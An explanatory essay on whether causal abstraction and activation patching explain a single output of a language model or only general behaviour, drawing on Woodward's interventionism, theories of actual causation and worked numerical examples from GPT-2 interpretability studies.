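# Does causal abstraction explain individual neural network outputs or only types of behaviour?

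## What is the difference between explaining one output and explaining a kind of behaviour?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is an early and much-studied example. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". One can ask why it wrote "Mary" here, or how it handles sentences of this sort in general, where two people appear, one is named again, and the other is the natural way to finish.

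Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave a fairly detailed answer to the general question in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They proposed that the network finds all the names so far, drops any name that occurs twice and outputs the one left over. They traced these steps to 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a subset of a network's parts and connections that they consider responsible for a behaviour.

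This explanation may also hold for the particular sentence, where "John" occurs twice and so drops out, leaving "Mary", but the evidence doesn't establish that. Wang and colleagues measured the effects of these heads as averages over many sentences. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small completed 79.7% of the test sentences correctly, and the three steps alone don't explain what happened in the rest. If the network sometimes does something else when it fails, it might also do something else on some of the occasions when it succeeds.

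Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, distinguish "capability circuits", which show how a network implements a skill, from "query circuits", which show how it got from one input to its output. They hold that capability circuits do not explain why a model answered a specific query as it did. One of their motivating cases is a medical system that decides whether a patient should have surgery. The clinician needs to know whether this decision rests on a spurious shortcut, even if the system usually reasons well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead seek to explain how a network generalises to inputs it has not seen. They set aside explanations of particular results, such as a medical diagnosis.

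Papers use the word "mechanistic" in different ways. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts "local" explanations of a specific output with "mechanistic" explanations of the whole model, which makes a mechanistic explanation of one output sound like a contradiction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts work on single queries and work on capabilities as two branches of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks through their internal computations. The second usage seems better, because whether an explanation refers to a network's internals is independent of whether it concerns one output.

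### A network as a causal system

A forward pass is one run of a network from an input to an output. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the pass begins by turning each token into a list of numbers. The layers then add to these lists one after another. If h₀ is the starting list and hₖ the list after layer k, then, leaving out some rescaling,

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

where aₖ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and mₖ that of a second block, which transforms each position in the text separately. After the last layer the network converts the list at the final position into a score for every possible next token. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network computes along the way. Activations differ from the weights, the numbers that training has fixed: the weights stay the same on every forward pass, while the activations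 depend on the input.

The same input gives the same scores each time. (Chance comes in only afterwards, if a program draws a token from the resulting probabilities.) Researchers can also read and change any activation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the main theoretical paper on the subject, contrasts this with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or manipulate the small parts with perfect precision. So a lack of access is not what makes single outputs hard to explain. In one sense a complete explanation of "Mary" is always available, since one could list every multiplication and addition that led to it. But as a post from the Stanford AI Lab points out, such a list does not answer the questions people actually have.

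What they want is a smaller description, and a causal model can supply one. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each that fixes its value from the values of others. The Stanford post uses a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis about how it does so has three variables:

- S₁ is the sum of the first two inputs.
- w is the third input.
- S₂, the output, is S₁ + w.

For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, the model gives S₁ = 4, w = 5 and S₂ = 9. An intervention sets a variable directly, so that its usual causes no longer affect it, and leaves the other rules unchanged. If we set S₁ to 9, the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14. The first two inputs are still 1 and 3, but they no longer affect the output. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe an intervention as replacing a variable's rule with a constant.

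Causal abstraction is a theory of when a small model like this one correctly describes a larger system, such as a trained network. Roughly, the description is correct when we can match the small model's variables to the network's activations so that interventions on the two have corresponding effects.

The same few lines about the adder can yield both a particular claim and a general one. "Had S₁ been 9, the output would have been 14" is about the run on 1, 3 and 5, while the rules apply to any three numbers.

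### Four kinds of causal claim

Philosophers draw finer distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) classifies causal claims by whether they concern particular things or kinds of thing, and by whether they relate happenings, such as a drought, or variables, such as how much water a plant gets. It calls the relation between happenings "causation" and the relation between variables "influence". In each cell of the table, the first example comes from the entry and the second adapts it to the name task.

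| | Particular | Kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Causation (happenings) | The drought caused the famine. The second "John" in this sentence caused the network to write "Mary". | Drowsy driving causes crashes. Repeating a name causes language models to write the other one. |
| Influence (variables) | How much I water my plant influences how tall it grows. Which name this sentence repeats influences which name GPT-2 small writes after it. | How much novocaine a patient receives affects how much pain they will feel. Which name a sentence repeats influences which name language models write. |

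A trained network fits the table awkwardly. With its weights fixed it is a particular object, as my plant is. But the plant grows up once, with whatever water it got, whereas GPT-2 small can take in any text that fits, as often as anyone likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a useful way of putting this. It calls the values that come from outside a model the "context", and the equations together with a context a "world". For a network, the architecture and weights play the part of the equations and the prompt plays the part of the context, so that each forward pass is a world of its own. A causal model of GPT-2 small is then particular as regards the system and general as regards the inputs. The notation will not reveal which of the two someone has in mind, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the metaphysics of causation observes,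 the formalism is much the same for both kinds of influence. (The philosopher James Woodward, whose account of causal explanation Geiger and colleagues broadly adopt, defined influence for kinds of variable.)

An answer to "Why did it write 'Mary' here?" belongs in the top left cell, but even a correct model of one particular occasion isn't enough to provide it. In an example from the *Causal Models* entry, a window breaks if either Billy or Suzy throws a rock. Suzy throws, Billy doesn't, and the window breaks. A model of this episode covers only one place and time, but it still contains an arrow from Billy to the window, because Billy's throwing would have mattered in other circumstances. Yet nobody would say that Billy broke the window by standing there. To find the actual cause, the event that brought about this effect in this case, we need the values the variables took and a further criterion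 for identifying causes from them. Similarly, an attention head may be able to change the last word GPT-2 small writes without having had any part in producing this "Mary".

A causal claim about a particular event doesn't imply a general one, and a general claim can be true without any particular instance. If a golfer's ball hits a tree and bounces into the hole, hitting the tree caused the hole-in-one, even though hitting trees doesn't cause holes-in-one in general. Conversely, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death even if nobody has ever drunk one. Philosophers disagree about which kind of claim is more basic. Some take general claims to be summaries of particular ones, others ground particular claims in general regularities, and Ellery Eells held that neither comes first. Whichever view is right, a network's odd completion could have a cause that doesn't have a similar effect on any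 other prompt.

Philosophers usually label the two columns "token" and "type". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) lists the variants "singular" or "actual" for the first and "general" or "population-level" for the second. "Token" is confusing with language models because it already means a unit of text, so a "token explanation" could be an explanation of a word fragment. "Actual" is not much better, because "actual cause" also has the narrower sense that the Billy and Suzy example illustrates. We can avoid both problems by using "single-case explanation" for why one output occurred on one run, and "general explanation" for why a kind of output occurs across a class of inputs.

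### Three meanings of "individual"

An "individual" output or behaviour can mean one that belongs to one network rather than many, comes from one input rather than many, or is one exact output rather than a category of outputs. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found is individual only in the first sense. It belongs to one network, but it covers a large family of sentences and concerns which of two names the network rates as more likely.

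The GPT-2 small result does not show that another model does the task with corresponding parts, or by the same three steps. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly stable across training and model size while the components that implement it change. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) draws a more pessimistic conclusion about the components. If the differences it found between models with about a billion parameters persist in the largest ones, each large model will need its own analysis, though some regularities may hold for a whole class of models. Further training also turns one network into a slightly different one. Geiger and colleagues remark that we almost never want to understand just one artefact at one moment, and would usually like to know what it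 will do after more training too.

Inputs are where the contrast between single-case and general explanation properly lies. The standard way to build a capability circuit, as Wu and Barez set it out, gives each connection e in the network a score

aₑ = average over all q in D of [ L(q, with e corrupted) − L(q) ]

where D is a set of prompts, L measures how well the network does on a prompt, and corrupting a connection means feeding it the signal from an altered prompt. An average hides a good deal. Suppose that corrupting one connection costs a point on each of a hundred prompts, and that corrupting another costs ten points on ten prompts and nothing on the rest. The two get the same score, and for ninety of the prompts the second is irrelevant. Causal abstraction is no less general in its ambitions. In the adder example, one matching intervention is a piece of evidence for the hypothesis,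 and only agreement on all inputs establishes it. Even when Geiger and colleagues describe the narrowest target they can think of, one artefact at one specific time, the thing to explain is a whole mapping from inputs to outputs.

The remaining ambiguity, about outputs, is easier to overlook. Over 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Yet the average probability of the right name was only 49%. Roughly half of the probability went elsewhere, and very little of it can have gone to the other name. (This may also be why a test that asks for the right word, and not just for the better of two names, gives a figure nearer 80%.)

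So the three steps explain why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it outputs "Mary" rather than "the". The experiments had the same focus. To disable a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its activation with an average over sentences with other names, which removes the information about which name the head is passing on but keeps the information that it is passing on a name.

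Some philosophers build this sort of contrast into causation itself. On Jonathan Schaffer's view, which the metaphysics entry describes, a cause rather than some alternative brings about an effect rather than some alternative. Susan was arrested because she stole the bike rather than buying it, but not because she stole the bike rather than the canoe, if the shop would have caught her either way. In high-level causal models of networks, the contrast usually depends on how the model groups outputs. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, both matching or both differing. The network outputs a number, and their causal model represents only whether that number is above zero. The model can therefore explain why the answer was "different" on a given run, but it doesn't distinguish between runs that end in different positive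 numbers.

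## What does Woodward's account require of an explanation of one event?

If we ask why GPT-2 small wrote "Mary" rather than "John", we assume that it could have written "John", but only if something had been different. James Woodward builds on this idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003), which sets out a theory known as interventionism. In this theory, a cause is something one could change in order to change the effect. An explanation shows how the outcome would have differed if its causes had, which Woodward calls answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Geiger and colleagues broadly adopt this notion of causal explanation, so it is a fair standard for what a causal model of a network must provide to explain one output.

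### What counts as an intervention

The idea that we can change effects by manipulating their causes is older than Woodward's book. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains why the agent's freedom isn't enough to establish causation. Barometer readings correlate with storms because air pressure affects both. Setting the needle by hand should break the correlation, but not if the experimenter checks the air pressure first and freely chooses to set the needle to match. Storms will still follow low readings, although the barometer doesn't affect the weather. Similarly, a doctor who freely gives patients a useless drug may help them through the placebo effect.

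Woodward therefore leaves the agent out and puts conditions on the change itself. Let X be the supposed cause, Y the supposed effect, and I whatever process changes X. Then I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

- M1: I is the only cause of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- M2: I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- M3: Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
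- M4: I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

Suppose a gardener wants to find out whether water makes a plant taller. Rain must not add to the water the gardener gives (M1). The gardener must not use a high-pressure hose that damages the plant (M2), or water more on sunny days, when the plant would have grown more anyway (M3). Nobody should change the fertiliser at the same time (M4). The placebo case violates M2, and the barometer case violates M3.

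These conditions are themselves full of causal terms, so they can't reduce causation to something else, and Woodward doesn't try to. The circle is fairly harmless, because one can check all four without knowing whether X causes Y, which is what the experiment is supposed to find out. Nor does anyone have to be able to carry out the intervention. The moon's gravity causes the tides, even if every physical way of moving the moon would also disturb the tides directly, because Newton's theory gives a definite answer about what would happen if only the moon's pull were different. (With networks the difficulty is not setting the numbers, which is easy, but whether a given change is clean enough to satisfy the other conditions.)

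### Two routes that cancel

Even with a clear notion of intervention, "X causes Y" can mean several things. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, X affects Y both directly and through a third variable Z:

Z = bX
Y = aX + cZ

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = (a + bc)X. If a = −bc, the two routes cancel and no intervention on X alone will change Y. For example, if b = 2, c = 3 and a = −6, then X = 1 gives Z = 2 and Y = −6 + 6 = 0, while X = 5 gives Z = 10 and Y = −30 + 30 = 0.

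So X is not a total cause of Y, because a total cause changes its effect when we intervene on it alone. But X is a direct cause of Y, which means that Y changes with X when we hold every other variable in the model fixed by separate interventions. If we hold Z at 2 and raise X from 1 to 5, Y falls from 0 to −24.

X also matters by way of Z, and Woodward's notion of a contributing cause covers this. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y and some intervention on X changes Y when we hold the variables outside that chain fixed. In the example, we can add a variable W to the other route, so that W = −6X and Y = W + 3Z. If we hold W at −6 and raise X from 1 to 5, Z rises to 10 and Y goes from 0 to 24. A chain of direct causes isn't enough by itself, because the steps may combine so that no change at the start affects the end.

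Cancellation can realistically happen in a transformer, where each layer adds to the same list of numbers and one layer's contribution can undo another's. In this example, an experimenter who changed X and saw no change in Y would be wrong to conclude that X plays no part.

These definitions all relate variables. Hall (2006) points out in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"* that actual causation instead relates events. We can know that X is a direct cause of Y without knowing what value either variable had on a particular occasion, or why it had that value.

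### From a generalisation to one event

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the standard form of an explanation of one event:

X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ
Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)
Therefore Y = y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

The top line gives the starting conditions, the middle line a generalisation, and the bottom line the event to explain. The stated values must be true, or nearly true, of the system. The generalisation must also be invariant, meaning that it stays true under at least some interventions on the X variables. At least one of these must be a "testing" intervention, one that would change the value of Y. Staying true under some change or other is not enough, because any true statement about a plant would stay true if the price of tea changed.

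Their own example is the height of a particular plant, which depends on water (X₁) and fertiliser (X₂):

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

U stands for unknown sources of error. To see the form at work, let us invent some numbers. The plant gains 2 cm for each litre of water over the season and half a centimetre for each gram of fertiliser, and U is 5 cm. It received 20 litres and 30 grams and grew to 60 cm. Then

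X₁ = 20, X₂ = 30
Y = 2X₁ + 0.5X₂ + 5
Therefore Y = 40 + 15 + 5 = 60

The formula also covers cases that didn't happen. With 15 litres, the plant would have reached 50 cm. Without fertiliser, it would have reached 45 cm, and with both changes, 35 cm. The colour of the pot is not part of the explanation, because repainting the pot wouldn't have changed the height.

The formula is far from a law of nature. At 500 litres it predicts a plant more than ten metres tall, when the plant would have drowned. It also fails if the gardener gives the plant most of its water on the last day of the season. Hitchcock and Woodward attribute this failure to a variable that is too coarse, since total water leaves out when the plant was watered. The formula still explains the 60 cm. In an older tradition going back to Carl Hempel, explaining an event meant showing that it was to be expected given the laws of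 nature. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, had already replaced laws with generalisations that are stable under certain sorts of change.

The explanation doesn't account for the 5 cm in U, which come from whatever else affected this plant. A formula fitted to a whole field of plants might be right on average and still be 5 cm off for this one. A neural network's weights and input fix its scores, so no part of a score can be attributed to unknown influences. If a high-level model's prediction for one run is off, the model omits something or gets something wrong.

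### General about what?

An explanation of this form explains a single event, the height that one plant reached. But the starting conditions explain that height only when combined with the formula, so the explanation includes a generalisation. On Woodward's view, it would therefore be a mistake to treat single-case and general explanation as rivals. The important question is which cases the generalisation has to cover.

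Hitchcock and Woodward say that the explanation doesn't have to cover other plants. Some plants may not obey the formula, and some may even have got exactly 20 litres and 30 grams and ended up at another height. They want the explanation to cover other states that the same plant could have been in. They compare two imaginary neural circuits, one shared by snails and human beings and the other found in a single species of snail. Generalisations about the shared circuit apply to many more animals, but that doesn't make them better at explaining any one snail's behaviour. If they are right, a circuit in GPT-2 small can explain what GPT-2 small does whether or not any other language model has one like it.

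It's less obvious what "the same system" is for a network than for a plant, because a plant grows up only once and a network runs many times. If the system is the network, the generalisation should presumably cover many prompts. If the system is the network working on one prompt, the generalisation only has to describe how the output would have changed if some activation on that run had been different.

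According to *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018), the generalisation need only hold in some background circumstances, as long as these include the actual ones. This favours the narrower reading as a minimum requirement. Their example is a car that accelerates because the driver pressed the gas pedal. The explanation holds even though pressing the pedal does nothing in cars where it isn't properly connected to the motor, provided that in this car at this moment, leaving the pedal alone would have made a difference.

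Now suppose a car with a broken pedal cable is rolling down a steep hill while the driver presses the pedal. The driver pressed the pedal, the car accelerated, and pressing the pedal makes cars in general accelerate. All of this is true, but it doesn't explain why this car sped up, because its acceleration didn't depend on the pedal. The same problem can arise when we explain a single output with a circuit found by averaging over many prompts. The output has to depend on the circuit on the run in question, and a high average doesn't guarantee that.

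It also matters how the cases covered by a generalisation are spread out. Galileo's law of free fall, h = 4.9t², relates the height of a drop in metres to the time it takes in seconds. Hitchcock and Woodward construct an artificial variant with an extra term that is zero only at a few selected heights. The variant gives the right answer at those heights, including the one from which the object actually fell, and a wrong answer everywhere else. They compare it to a stopped watch and don't count it as an explanation. They therefore require a generalisation to hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values. It is clear what a neighbourhood of a height is, but much less clear for a sentence, whose nearest neighbour could be the one with "Tom" in place of "John" or the one with the names in the opposite order. A high-level model that matched a network on a scattered set of tested inputs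 might have the same problem as the artificial law.

Woodward doesn't always require an explanation to set out a generalisation and starting conditions in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, interventionists count many true singular claims as explanatory if they answer what-if questions. "The car accelerated because Mary pressed the pedal" is a good explanation, though not a very deep one.

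### Depth

Hitchcock and Woodward rank explanations that meet the minimum mostly by the range of changes under which the generalisation holds. An explanation is deeper when we can use its generalisation to answer more what-if questions about the event.

Suppose an object takes 3 seconds to fall. By Galileo's law it fell 44.1 metres, and from twice that height it would have taken about 4.2 seconds. We can't use the law to work out how long the fall would have taken on Mars, because its constant, 4.9, is only right near the surface of the Earth. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so we can use them to calculate that the fall would have taken about 4.9 seconds on Mars. They deepen the explanation by showing how the outcome depends on something that the shallower generalisation treats as background. Hitchcock and Woodward think this may be the most fundamental way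 to deepen an explanation.

An explanation isn't deeper just because it covers more things. If we join Galileo's law to Boyle's law, the result applies to both falling objects and gases, but it adds nothing to the explanation of why this object took 3 seconds to fall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* calls the number of systems a generalisation applies to its "scope", and distinguishes this from depth.

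Depth can conflict with accuracy. A physiological theory of plant growth would be deeper than the formula for water and fertiliser, yet it might predict this plant's height less well. Hitchcock and Woodward don't rank depth against accuracy, and I think the choice depends on the question. Someone who wants to understand one output has a reason to prefer the generalisation that is accurate near the actual values, even if it fails further away.

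Blanchard and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a generalisation can hold more reliably when background circumstances vary. The first, breadth, is holding in a wider range of circumstances. Suppose that Mary has a gene that makes people take risks, and yesterday she went bungee-jumping. "The gene causes risk-taking" holds far more widely than "The gene causes bungee-jumping", which holds only where there is somewhere to jump and the person can afford it. The second, guidance, is naming a condition that a vaguer explanation leaves out. Suppose that John has heart disease and high cholesterol. Only low-density cholesterol does the damage, so it's better to say that low-density cholesterol caused the disease, even though this explanation doesn't apply in any more circumstances than the vaguer one.

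Both changes improve the explanation in their view, and I agree about John. In Mary's case, however, the improvement comes partly from changing what we are explaining. We wanted to know why she went bungee-jumping, but we learn only why she did something risky. If she could as easily have gone rock climbing, the broader explanation doesn't show why she chose bungee-jumping. Similarly, when a high-level model of a network groups outputs together, the explanation can become more reliable because what it explains is less specific.

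Measuring depth this way may also favour the wrong explanations. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that if the best explanation is the one that answers the most what-if questions, then the lowest-level explanation will always be best. A description of every molecule in a gas lets us ask about changes to each molecule, while a description in terms of pressure and temperature doesn't. For a network, the deepest explanation of "Mary" would then be the complete list of multiplications and additions, which nobody finds helpful. Franklin-Hall adds that Woodward's later papers complicate this conclusion.

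Woodward later argued, in 2021, that coarse variables can make fine ones irrelevant. Once we know a gas's pressure and temperature, the details of its molecules make almost no further difference to its large-scale behaviour. The network that adds three numbers works the same way, if the hypothesis about it is correct. When S₁, the sum of the first two inputs, is 4, the output doesn't depend on whether those inputs were 1 and 3 or 2 and 2, so we can leave such details out when we explain the output.

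I think this answers Franklin-Hall's objection reasonably well where the irrelevance is exact. Where it is only approximate, as with the gas, the omitted details still affect the outcome, and on a particular occasion they may affect it a lot. The answer also permits leaving out the details without showing that the shorter explanation is better. The encyclopedia's case of smoking and lung cancer helps a little. Each carcinogen in smoke accounts for only some of the cancers, while smoking accounts for most of them, so doctors and public health officials have good reason to talk about smoking. But that is a reason to prefer the coarse variable when explaining lung cancer in a population. For one patient's tumour, it may well matter which carcinogen caused it.

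### Strevens's objection

Michael Strevens, who has a rival theory, reviewed *Making Things Happen* in 2007. On his reading, Woodward derives causation between single events from causation between variables. That fits the definitions above, where direct, total and contributing causes all relate variables and the account of actual causes builds on them. Strevens objected that when Woodward explains a single event with a generalisation about variables, the explanation lets in backup causes, which would have produced the event if the real cause had failed but in fact did nothing.

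A small example shows how this can happen. A gardener waters a plant, and a sprinkler stands ready to come on if the gardener forgets. Let G be 1 if the gardener waters, A be 1 if the sprinkler is armed, S be 1 if the sprinkler comes on, and Y be 1 if the plant survives:

S = A × (1 − G)
Y = 1 if G = 1 or S = 1, and otherwise 0

The gardener waters, so G = 1, A = 1, S = 0 and Y = 1. Suppose we leave out S and explain the survival with G and A. The equations then reduce to the rule that the plant survives if G = 1 or A = 1. The starting conditions are true, and the rule is invariant under a testing intervention, since setting both G and A to 0 would kill the plant. So "the gardener watered it and the sprinkler was armed" satisfies Hitchcock and Woodward's form, although the sprinkler never came on. Worse, the rule treats the gardener and the sprinkler alike, so we can't tell from it which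 of them kept the plant alive.

Treating the sprinkler as background instead of including it in the starting conditions doesn't help. With the sprinkler armed, the plant survives whether or not the gardener waters, so the difference that G makes by itself is 1 − 1 = 0. The gardener alone then fails the test, as does the sprinkler alone, and only the pair passes. The objection therefore seems to me correct about the form as it stands.

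Interventionists can tell the two apart by putting S back into the model and holding it at its actual value of 0. The plant then dies when the gardener doesn't water. Definitions of an actual cause, including Woodward's, use combinations of interventions like this one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability, these definitions handle many of the standard problem cases, though not all. However, this test comes from the theory of actual causation, and the form of explanation doesn't include it.

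Strevens and Woodward's published debate was largely about a different issue, whether Woodward makes causal facts relative to a person's perspective. As McCain (2015) describes it in *Interventionism Defended*, Strevens charged that he does, because whether X counts as a cause of Y can depend on which variables are in the model. According to McCain, Woodward replied in *Response to Strevens* (2008) that X may be a cause relative to some perspective, but is then also a cause without qualification. Strevens was not satisfied, but McCain sides with Woodward.

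This answer may meet the charge of relativity, but it doesn't exclude the sprinkler from the explanation. The armed sprinkler is a contributing cause of survival, because whether it is armed determines survival when the gardener stays at home. Adding variables won't change that. Woodward's more recent statement of the form, in the 2023 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal explanation written with Lauren Ross, doesn't exclude the sprinkler either. It requires a true causal generalisation, starting conditions from which the event follows, and information about how the event would change if those conditions did.

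Strevens's own theory starts from a single event and everything in fundamental physics that influenced it. It then removes or weakens each item as far as it can while what remains still guarantees the event. For a shattered window, this removes the exact path of each splinter. But backup causes are a problem for this theory too. Suppose Billy's rock shatters a bottle a moment before Suzy's rock arrives. Suzy's throw would also have guaranteed a broken bottle, so Strevens has to rule it out by saying that the two throws are not physically similar enough to count as one kind of process. Ross and Woodward point out that this has to hold even if the rocks have the same mass and speed and follow almost the same path. They don't call such judgements obviously wrong, but they would like a more principled basis for them.

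A defender of Woodward could reply that the sprinkler belongs in the explanation. Anyone who wants to know what the plant's survival depended on should hear about it, and anyone who wanted to kill the plant would have to disable it. That seems a fair answer to "What would it have taken for the plant to die?", but it doesn't answer "What kept it alive?" To answer the second question, we have to require that each starting condition in the explanation be an actual cause of the event. We can't tell from the generalisation and the true starting values which conditions are actual causes, because the rule treats the gardener's watering and the armed sprinkler exactly alike.

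## What does activation patching on one forward pass show?

Researchers can test whether part of a network contributed to an output by changing what that part computed and observing the effect on the output. The usual method is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one forward pass with its value from another. Causal abstraction researchers call the same operation an interchange intervention.

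Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with subject-verb agreement. After "The manager", a language model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The managers" it should prefer "are". Suppose we want to test one attention head on "The manager". This is the base input, whose run we alter. "The managers" is the source input, whose run supplies the replacement. The steps are:

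1. Run the network on "The managers" and store the head's activation.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record the gap, which is the score of "are" minus the score of "is".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but overwrite the head's activation with the stored one and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Subtract the gap in step 2 from the gap in step 3.

The result is the head's indirect effect. Changing the noun in the prompt would affect the output by many routes, and the indirect effect measures how much changes when only this head behaves as if the noun were plural. Here are some invented numbers:

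| Run | Score of "is" | Score of "are" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The manager" | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| "The managers" | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| "The manager", with the head patched | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The indirect effect is −1 − (−3) = 2. Changing the noun itself moves the gap by 7, so the patch produces a little under 30% of that change. It lowers the odds of "is" against "are" from about 20 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, but "is" remains the more likely output.

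### A clean change to what?

If the variable we change is the activation itself, a patch meets Woodward's conditions M1 to M4 about as well as any experiment could. Overwriting the activation cuts it off from its usual causes, and the change can reach the output only through the head. The source input sets the new value but has no other effect on the patched run, and everything else that affects the output stays the same.

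The conditions are harder to meet for the variables people usually care about, such as whether the network represents the subject as plural. The stored activation may carry anything that distinguishes "The managers" from "The manager", including the final "s". If the output changed because of the spelling, the patch affected it by a route that bypasses grammatical number, which violates M2. With "The dogs" as the source input, the activation might also carry the difference between people and animals. This is a good reason to choose a source input that differs from the base input as little as possible, as Mueller does.

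A single patch therefore supports a narrow claim. In the example, if this head's activation on "The manager" had been what it is on "The managers", the gap would have been −1 rather than −3. That answers one of Woodward's what-if questions about this run. The patch doesn't show that the head would matter on another prompt, or that the head passes on grammatical number. An effect of zero wouldn't show that the head did nothing, because another part of the network might have been doing the same work.

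### The choice of replacement

Mueller describes three alternatives to taking the replacement value from a closely matched prompt: the activation's average over a sample of general text, its value on a randomly chosen unrelated input, and zero. Mueller notes that researchers generally consider zero unprincipled unless the unit's default value is 0.

The choice can change the verdict. Suppose that the scores on "The manager" depend on two activations, N and V, as follows, with the rest of the run held as it was:

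score of "is" = 3.5 − 0.5N + 0.5V
score of "are" = 1.5 + 0.5N + 0.5V

N is −1 after a singular subject, 1 after a plural one and −0.4 on average over general text. V is 4 when a verb should come next and 1 on average. On "The manager", N = −1 and V = 4, which gives the earlier scores of 6 and 3. The table lists what happens when we replace one of the two activations.

| Source of the replacement | N: change in gap | N: change in "is" | V: change in gap | V: change in "is" |
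|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The managers" | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| "The teacher" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over general text | +0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Zero | +1 | −0.5 | 0 | −2 |

An experimenter who used "The teacher" as the source input would conclude that neither activation matters. With "The managers" as the source, only N seems to matter. If we instead set the activations to zero and measure only the score of "is", V matters four times as much as N.

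All of these results are correct. V raises the scores of "is" and "are" equally, so it doesn't help explain why the network prefers "is" to "are", but it may well help explain why the network prefers "is" to a word that isn't a verb. Before we can say whether a head mattered on a run, we have to choose a replacement, which determines the alternative to the actual activation, and a measure, which determines the alternative to the actual output.

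### Can anyone check a claim about one prompt?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers often make stronger claims than their evidence supports. They sort claims with a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, using a model that refuses harmful requests as their example:

- **Association.** An activation predicts whether the model refuses. This shows that someone could read refusal off the activation, but not that the model uses it.
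- **Intervention.** Changing the activation changes how often the model refuses, under the conditions tested.
- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt the model complied with a harmful request, and a certain change to the activation would have made it refuse.

Evidence at one level doesn't establish claims at the next, so an average effect over many prompts doesn't show that the patched components were necessary on any particular prompt.

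Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims about one prompt "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They also examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest a higher level than the method reached. (Language models did the classifying. When the researchers checked 43 of the claims against the papers, 84% needed no correction.)

In medicine, it is hard to infer a drug's effect on one patient from its average effect. Suppose half the patients given a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure some patients and harm just as many others. The trial can't settle which, or show what would have happened to a particular patient if treated differently, because nobody can both give the same patient the drug and withhold it in identical circumstances.

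This problem doesn't arise with a network, because we can run it on the same prompt twice, with and without the patch, and keep everything else the same. Rounding can vary slightly with the hardware, but this matters only when two words are almost equally likely. Anyone who measures an average effect by patching has already compared the two runs on each prompt, and then averaged the results.

Joshi and colleagues argue that patching alone can't tell us what a model would have written in a particular case. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have written if its layer-5 activation had been the one it has on "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method answers such questions in three steps. Abduction uses what happened to infer the hidden factors in this case, action makes the change, and prediction works out the result with those hidden factors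 held fixed. Standard patching, they say, carries out the action but lacks the causal model that the other two steps require.

Activation patching seems to fully answer a counterfactual question about the activation itself. We know the prompt and the weights, which determine the whole run, so there are no hidden factors to infer. The network is its own causal model, and running the later layers gives the prediction. If the patched run ends in "Rome", the model would have written "Rome" had the activation taken the patched value. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when activation patching in a transformer coincides with a counterfactual. For literal claims about activations, with the prompt held fixed, it always seems to.

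Their doubt is much more convincing when the claim is about what the activation represents. We can't conclude from the patch that the model would have written "Rome" if it had represented the tower as being in Rome, because the activation from the Colosseum prompt may also carry Italy, amphitheatres, or simply the word "Rome" ready for output. Joshi and colleagues give a similar example. If sentiment and topic always change together in the available data, we can't tell from that data which of them a feature represents.

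We can fix this by finding inputs that separate the candidates, which is one form that controlled supervision could take. In the agreement example, "The children" is plural without a final "s", and "The boss" has a final "s" but is singular. If patching from "The children" moves the gap and patching from "The boss" doesn't, the head is probably not passing on the spelling. So one prompt and its patched rerun are enough to measure what an activation did on that prompt, but we need evidence from other prompts to say what the activation meant.

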